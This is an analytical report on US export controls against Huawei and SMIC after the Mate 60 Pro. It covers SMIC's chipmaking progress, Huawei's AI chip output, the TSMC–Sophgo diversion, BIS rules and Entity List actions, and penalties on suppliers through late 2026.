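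In September 2026 Huawei tried to get round the problem by stacking one piece of silicon on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a photograph of the resulting Kirin 9050 Pro. The photograph shows two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for computing circuits and the other for memory. An online analyst quoted in the report thinks that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2. According to the same report, the research firm Bernstein says that the chip cut Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three.

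Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims a 55 per cent increase in transistor density without a new manufacturing process. Huawei gets this figure by counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Other companies can stack chips too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that by Huawei's method an AMD processor due in 2026 would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million. Huawei also seems unable or unwilling to use the new chip widely. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that it went into the Mate 90 Pro Max, at 9,499 yuan, while the cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro got the Kirin 9030 and 9035.

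So Huawei's phones are catching up faster than SMIC's chipmaking. At 7nm, SMIC had been about five years behind TSMC. Huawei's phones were using chips made with TSMC's 5nm process in 2020, and SMIC had still not matched that process six years later. Patel and colleagues had defined 5nm as more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, so SMIC's N+3 process also falls short of their forecast.

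Estevez's prediction about the machines depended on nobody being able to repair them, but plenty of help was available, and old tools last a long time with that kind of support. Two of CSIS's industry sources said that South Korean companies had been instrumental in supplying parts and maintenance for American equipment. When the phone came out, neither Japan nor the Netherlands had an equivalent of the American rule that stops citizens from helping advanced Chinese plants. Even American companies could still legally support older production lines in December 2025. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) saw reason to suspect that some Chinese customers had used this to get advice on advanced lines.

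China is also trying to replace SMIC's old DUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Turning a prototype into a reliable factory tool could take many years. If China succeeds, the condition of those DUV machines will matter much less.

### How much can SMIC make?

Patel and colleagues based the forecast of 30,000 wafers a month on what they had heard about SMIC's first 7nm plant, which was that it would have 15 advanced DUV machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each machine could print 165 layers an hour and that each wafer needed 60 such layers. Fifteen machines running for all 720 hours in a month would finish 29,700 wafers. The assumption of 60 layers was conservative, since they thought only about 40 were critical, but the calculation didn't allow for downtime.

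CSIS had a lower figure for SMIC's production at the time. One industry source said SMIC's two advanced plants could together process 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third of that capacity going to 7nm. Others expected the plants to reach 50,000 by the end of 2024, though 7nm would still share that capacity with 14nm. Capacity may also be spreading beyond SMIC. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, because the government told it to.

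### How many AI chips does Huawei get?

In 2025 Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Others thought the figure was in the millions. McGuire pointed to a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to double its output to 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. That is much closer to Kessler's estimate than to the 10 million a year that Patel and colleagues had thought SMIC could support. SMIC may have made fewer than that, because TSMC had made some of the silicon.

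Phones seem to have used much more of SMIC's 7nm capacity than AI chips did. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two large dies, so a wafer with 16 good dies, as in the worked example, makes eight chips. At that rate, 300,000 chips a year need about 3,100 wafers a month. Fifty million phone chips a year need nearly 10,000 wafers a month, and more if they are the larger ones that Huawei has used since 2023. On these rough numbers, phones were taking at least three times as much capacity as AI. Production of the phone that Estevez found "not that concerning" may therefore have helped the United States slightly, by using wafers that could have gone to AI chips.

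Huawei was still short of chips in September 2026. It had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference that supply could not keep up, Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Export controls have contributed to the shortage by cutting Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and Huawei now designs its own.

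Output is clearly growing, however. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in a single data centre, which is four-fifths of Kessler's estimate for everything Huawei could make in 2025. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (as relayed in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). This lead is less impressive because Nvidia's most advanced chips are not directly available there. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running them.

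Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans showed the gap in chip quality widening. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's in autumn 2025, and expected it to be 26 times as powerful by the third quarter of 2027. To match Nvidia's total computing power that year, Huawei would need about 200 million chips. Even with 30 per cent yields and half of its 7nm wafers going to AI, that would take 11 million wafers, compared with TSMC's entire output of about 17 million a year. Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, which improves its position in 2027 but does little to narrow the gap.

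Huawei compensates by linking weaker chips together in clusters of up to 100,000, and a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks this is narrowing the effective gap. McGuire argued that even if Huawei could link its chips without any loss of performance, it would still have too few of them. On AI chips, the evidence favours Estevez fairly strongly.

### Would China have done better without the controls?

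Export controls almost certainly slowed Huawei. In 2018 it launched a 7nm phone chip only weeks after Apple, and in 2019 it was selling a 7nm AI chip, a year before Nvidia had one. By 2026 it was about three years behind Apple in phone chips, even by Bernstein's favourable estimate, and much further behind Nvidia's best AI chips. It is hard to explain such a sharp reversal without Huawei's loss of access to TSMC, which resulted from controls imposed by Estevez's predecessors.

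SMIC is a harder case. It ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers might be at or near the global lead if the first Trump administration had not blocked such sales. That is the best argument that the controls slowed SMIC, but that decision was also made before Estevez took office. The effect of his own rules is less clear. SMIC missed the 5nm forecast after BIS tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The tighter controls may have caused this, but 5nm chips may also simply be very hard to make without EUV. CSIS found in 2023 that no major chipmaker had mass-produced them that way.

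The controls also helped SMIC by sending it Huawei's business. A chipmaker improves a new process by making large numbers of chips for a demanding customer, as TSMC does with Apple. Without the controls, SMIC might have had EUV machines but no comparable customer to learn from. Allen told the Senate in December 2025 that the controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese chip companies, and he warned against confident claims about what would have happened without them.

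## Which investigations and Entity List actions followed?

The Commerce Department was looking into the Mate 60 Pro's chip within ten days of the phone's release. More than three years later, it does not appear to have published any finding against SMIC. In the meantime, BIS tightened its rules several times, revoked licences, added well over a hundred entities to the Entity List and fined companies that had supplied SMIC and Huawei. The phone clearly prompted some of these actions, but many had other causes.

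### Did SMIC break the rules?

The Commerce Department said in early September 2023 that it was seeking more information on the "purported 7nm chip", according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral. On 7 September, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan would not give a date for an answer but said it was not "months down the road".

Some members of Congress wanted immediate action. On 6 September Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, called for an end to all technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. He argued that SMIC probably could not have made the chip without American technology and so may have violated the foreign direct product rule, according to South China Morning Post's *US lawmaker calls for end to all tech exports to Huawei, SMIC*.

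On 14 September, ten House Republicans, including Gallagher and Michael McCaul, sent Estevez a letter with seven demands (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They wanted BIS to revoke every licence for Huawei and SMIC and refuse new ones, even for SMIC's older production lines. They also asked for full financial sanctions, limits on imports of SMIC's chips, a wider foreign direct product rule and criminal charges against executives. Estevez could not have met all the demands himself, since only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

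Gallagher's legal argument does not depend on smuggling. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory that uses American equipment to make chips to Huawei's designs needs a licence to send them to Huawei. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium*, reported that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S partly with such equipment. If that is right, SMIC needed a licence to deliver the chips to Huawei even if it had bought every tool lawfully, and nobody has reported that it had one.

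At the hearing of 21 March 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had broken US rules. "Potentially, yes," Estevez answered, adding, "We will have to assess," as Alper and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters. McCaul replied that he was no scientist, "but I would say they did". Estevez would not say whether BIS was investigating SMIC, and he did not confirm that SMIC had made the chip. "We'll assume that it was SMIC," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024). SMIC's shares fell by as much as 5.5 per cent in Hong Kong. That was only their biggest intraday drop in about a month, so investors do not seem to have expected a severe punishment.

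Estevez also told the committee that SMIC's top plants had obtained their tools before the October 2022 rules. This does not answer Gallagher's point, because the foreign direct product rule restricts what a factory makes with American tools, regardless of when it bought them. It also does not show that SMIC obtained the tools lawfully, because some sales to SMIC had needed a licence since it was added to the Entity List in December 2020.

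Commerce has not explained why no finding followed. It may have had little to gain from one. SMIC was already on the Entity List, and BIS could cut off more of SMIC's supplies without proving that the company had broken the law. Proof would also have made BIS's remaining licences for SMIC harder to defend.

### Which measures were a response to the phone?

BIS issued new rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools on 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone's release. The changes to the chip rules corrected the 2022 limit on AI chips, which Estevez admitted BIS had got wrong, and had little to do with the phone. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Estevez at CSIS in January 2025, noted that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on Nvidia's H800, which the original limit had allowed.

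The new rules also required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with headquarters in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rules gave contract chipmakers new warning signs for spotting restricted designs. A companion rule amended the controls on chipmaking tools, which are more relevant to how SMIC made the Kirin 9000S. But BIS had probably drafted most of that rule before the phone came out, since it also had to coordinate its tool controls with Japan and the Netherlands.

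The clearest response to the phone came in late 2023, when Commerce sent dozens of letters to American suppliers suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced plant. BIS did not announce this action. *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, a February 2024 Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, cites three people who said the government was cutting off SMIC South after the plant made the phone's chip.

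Many suppliers had already stopped selling to SMIC South, but the letters halted shipments of millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from at least one supplier, Entegris. The company said it had a valid export licence, and Reuters found no evidence that it had broken any rules. So a supplier still had permission to sell to the most important plant more than a year after BIS announced a presumption of denial for such plants.

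BIS used the same method in 2026. It sent letters telling several American toolmakers to stop shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Such letters can take effect quickly and need no public rule, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell what BIS has restricted.

On 7 May 2024 Commerce revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for laptops and phones (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, 2024, *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*). Both companies confirmed this in securities filings (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). Fortune (2024) reported that the administration had come under pressure to do more after signs of progress in China's chip industry. The Mate 60 Pro was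 the best-known of those signs, so it probably contributed to the decision. But revoking the licences did nothing to stop SMIC from making chips, and it may have given Huawei another reason to order from SMIC.

### The rules and listings of December 2024

BIS issued its biggest package of controls on 2 December 2024, fifteen months after the phone's release. The package added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024). It also gave exporters eight new "red flags" to watch for.

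Estevez linked this package to multi-patterning, the method SMIC had used for the phone's chip. But he did not mention the phone, and by then he was more worried about AI chips made the same way.

On the same day, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries (BIS, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024). It placed sixteen of these entities under a new version of the foreign direct product rule because it judged that they were making advanced chips or might start to. Certain goods made abroad now needed an American licence to be sent to any of the sixteen.

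BIS listed much of China's chip-equipment industry, but far fewer separate companies than the "120 Chinese indigenous toolmakers" Estevez described to CSIS. The notice names 106 entities in its first and largest group, and not all of them are toolmakers. The group includes gas suppliers, makers of chemicals for chip production, and Huada Jiutian, which sells chip-design software. Many entries are branches of the same company. At least four carry the name of the toolmaker Naura, five belong to Piotech, another toolmaker, and five belong to Huada Jiutian.

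### The TSMC chips in Huawei's AI processor

In autumn 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found silicon made by TSMC, which was supposed to have stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that TSMC told Washington and Taipei in October that someone might have diverted a chip it had made for a customer. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC suspended shipments to it, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). On 18 October, Fortune (2024) had covered reports of a Commerce inquiry into TSMC's work for Huawei.

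This undermined Estevez's remark at Aspen three months earlier that Huawei was making the 910B "through brute force", because TSMC had made at least some of the silicon in ordinary production. When Estevez spoke at CSIS the following January, Allen said he had heard that TSMC had made a "supermajority" of all 910B chips.

Allen took this as a sign that the controls on tools had worked, since SMIC evidently could not make enough of the chips itself. That is a fair inference, but the same fact also shows a serious failure to enforce the rule meant to cut Huawei off from TSMC. John Moolenaar, who now chairs the House select committee on China, says Huawei obtained "millions" of Ascend dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024. Even one million would be several times what Kessler, Estevez's successor, thought Huawei could make in all of 2025.

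Estevez's comment on the case is hard to interpret. In the transcript, he says "I can't impede" Huawei's supply of chips for the 910B if they came from outside China. But he then says BIS had "done a fine job in doing that", which makes more sense if he said "can". He added that TSMC had worked with BIS to stop the supply.

BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. It issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule that month, setting out how contract chipmakers must check their customers. A chipmaker must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised designer ordered it or the chipmaker has evidence of a specified kind that it is not. This makes it harder for a front company to pass off an AI chip as something harmless. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* presents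 the rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures. Alper, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describes it as a response to the Sophgo case.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a fine of that size would imply at least $500 million in such transactions. Cao (2025) wrote in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear at the time how and when the case would end. BIS does not seem to have announced a penalty since.

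### Was the due-diligence rule still in force?

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the new rule was meant to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had announced two days before BIS released the new rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This weakened the due-diligence rule, because chipmakers could then argue that they no longer needed a licence to ship advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China. Some accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, say that the administration dropped the due-diligence rule itself, but its announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule.

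On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies with headquarters in China still needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The confirmation did not clearly cover a front company that hid its Chinese connections. In June Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim pressed for tighter rules on contract chipmakers (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026)). In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Kessler had failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

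Moolenaar proposed two remedies in an August letter to Kessler (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). BIS could state in guidance that the requirement still applied, or it could formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate requirement for chipmakers. He thought many companies were already following the stricter reading, but he did not want the others to have an excuse not to.

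A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and limited how chipmakers could overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). By then, chipmakers had gone eighteen months without a clear answer about a safeguard that BIS had created because of Huawei.

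### Did BIS lack the will or the means?

McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought BIS was avoiding action against SMIC for commercial reasons. In a letter of 4 November 2024, he told Estevez that BIS knew about a "shadow network" of companies around Peng Chip, a firm on the Entity List that helped Huawei evade the controls. He said BIS was letting the network operate "with impunity".

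McCaul's main complaint was about SMIC's licences. BIS presumed denial of licences to supply SMIC South but placed few restrictions on the rest of the company. Citing SemiAnalysis, McCaul wrote that a "wafer bridge" physically connected SMIC South to a less restricted plant. BIS could therefore refuse to let a supplier ship a part to SMIC South but approve the same part for the connected plant. He also wrote that BIS presumed, "likely without verification", that SMIC was obeying the conditions of its licences. He called for inspections of every SMIC plant and wanted BIS to pause all of SMIC's licences if China refused.

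McCaul overstated the evidence when he called SMIC South's 7nm chips "a smoking gun". He reasoned that the plant would have lacked American tools and parts if SMIC had kept to its licences. But SMIC already owned many of the tools, may have stockpiled parts, and could still get some supplies from other countries. The chips are much better evidence that SMIC broke the foreign direct product rule by supplying Huawei. McCaul's point about verification is stronger, because BIS could not know whether goods stayed in the plants it had approved.

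Commerce said only that it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Seeks Probe of SMIC's Compliance With US Export Controls*. Estevez had told McCaul's committee in March that BIS's budget for core export-control work had been flat since 2010 after inflation, and he wanted another $32 million, Export Compliance Daily reported. The enforcement office had only 150 agents. Its computer systems dated from the mid-2000s and used 1990s technology, so staff had to collect by hand the licensing data that Congress requested.

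Estevez made the same case at CSIS in January 2025. He said that the licensing workload had at least doubled with no added staff, and that he could not search electronically for the licences BIS had granted for a company on the Entity List. He asked for more licensing officers and "more gumshoe, as far as agents".

These shortages help to explain slow investigations, and perhaps why BIS missed Sophgo. They are a weaker answer to McCaul's complaint about licences. Even with more agents, BIS could not have inspected SMIC's plants without China's consent, and pausing the licences until China agreed would have taken little staff time or money. BIS chose to treat SMIC's plants differently, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

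### Who has paid?

The known fines have been against suppliers, which, unlike SMIC, have American business to protect. In 2023 Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for shipping over $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. When Allen asked about fines that were small compared with the sales, Estevez defended this one as "a pretty good settlement". He said BIS had started with a higher figure and had to consider whether the case was worth taking to court.

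Kessler's BIS was tougher on Applied Materials, one of the companies whose tools SMIC used to make the Kirin 9000S. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to China without a licence. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. According to BIS (2026), in 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials shipped them to South Korea for assembly and then to a Chinese company that had been on the Entity List since 2020. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies that company as SMIC and reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million. The fine was twice that value, the legal maximum, whereas Seagate had paid about 27 per cent of the value of its sales. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations.

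This is the closest there is to an official answer on whether SMIC obtained American tools illegally. SMIC did receive some tools that lacked the required licences, before the October 2022 rules that Estevez had used as his dividing line. But BIS penalised the seller, and in its announcement it did not mention the phone or say which SMIC plants received the tools.

The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for sending sensors and software to Huawei without a licence, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The shipments ran from September 2020 to September 2024, continuing after the phone came out.

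The Trump administration says it enforces the controls much more strictly than its predecessor did. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged seventeen people with smuggling chips and that export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. The departments did not explain the penalty figure. If it refers to total fines, it is hard to reconcile with the Seagate case, since eighteen times that settlement alone would be $5.4 billion.

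Some insiders give a very different account. One source told CBS News in December 2026 that cases about smuggled Nvidia chips "died inside Commerce", and the department's investigators turned to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.
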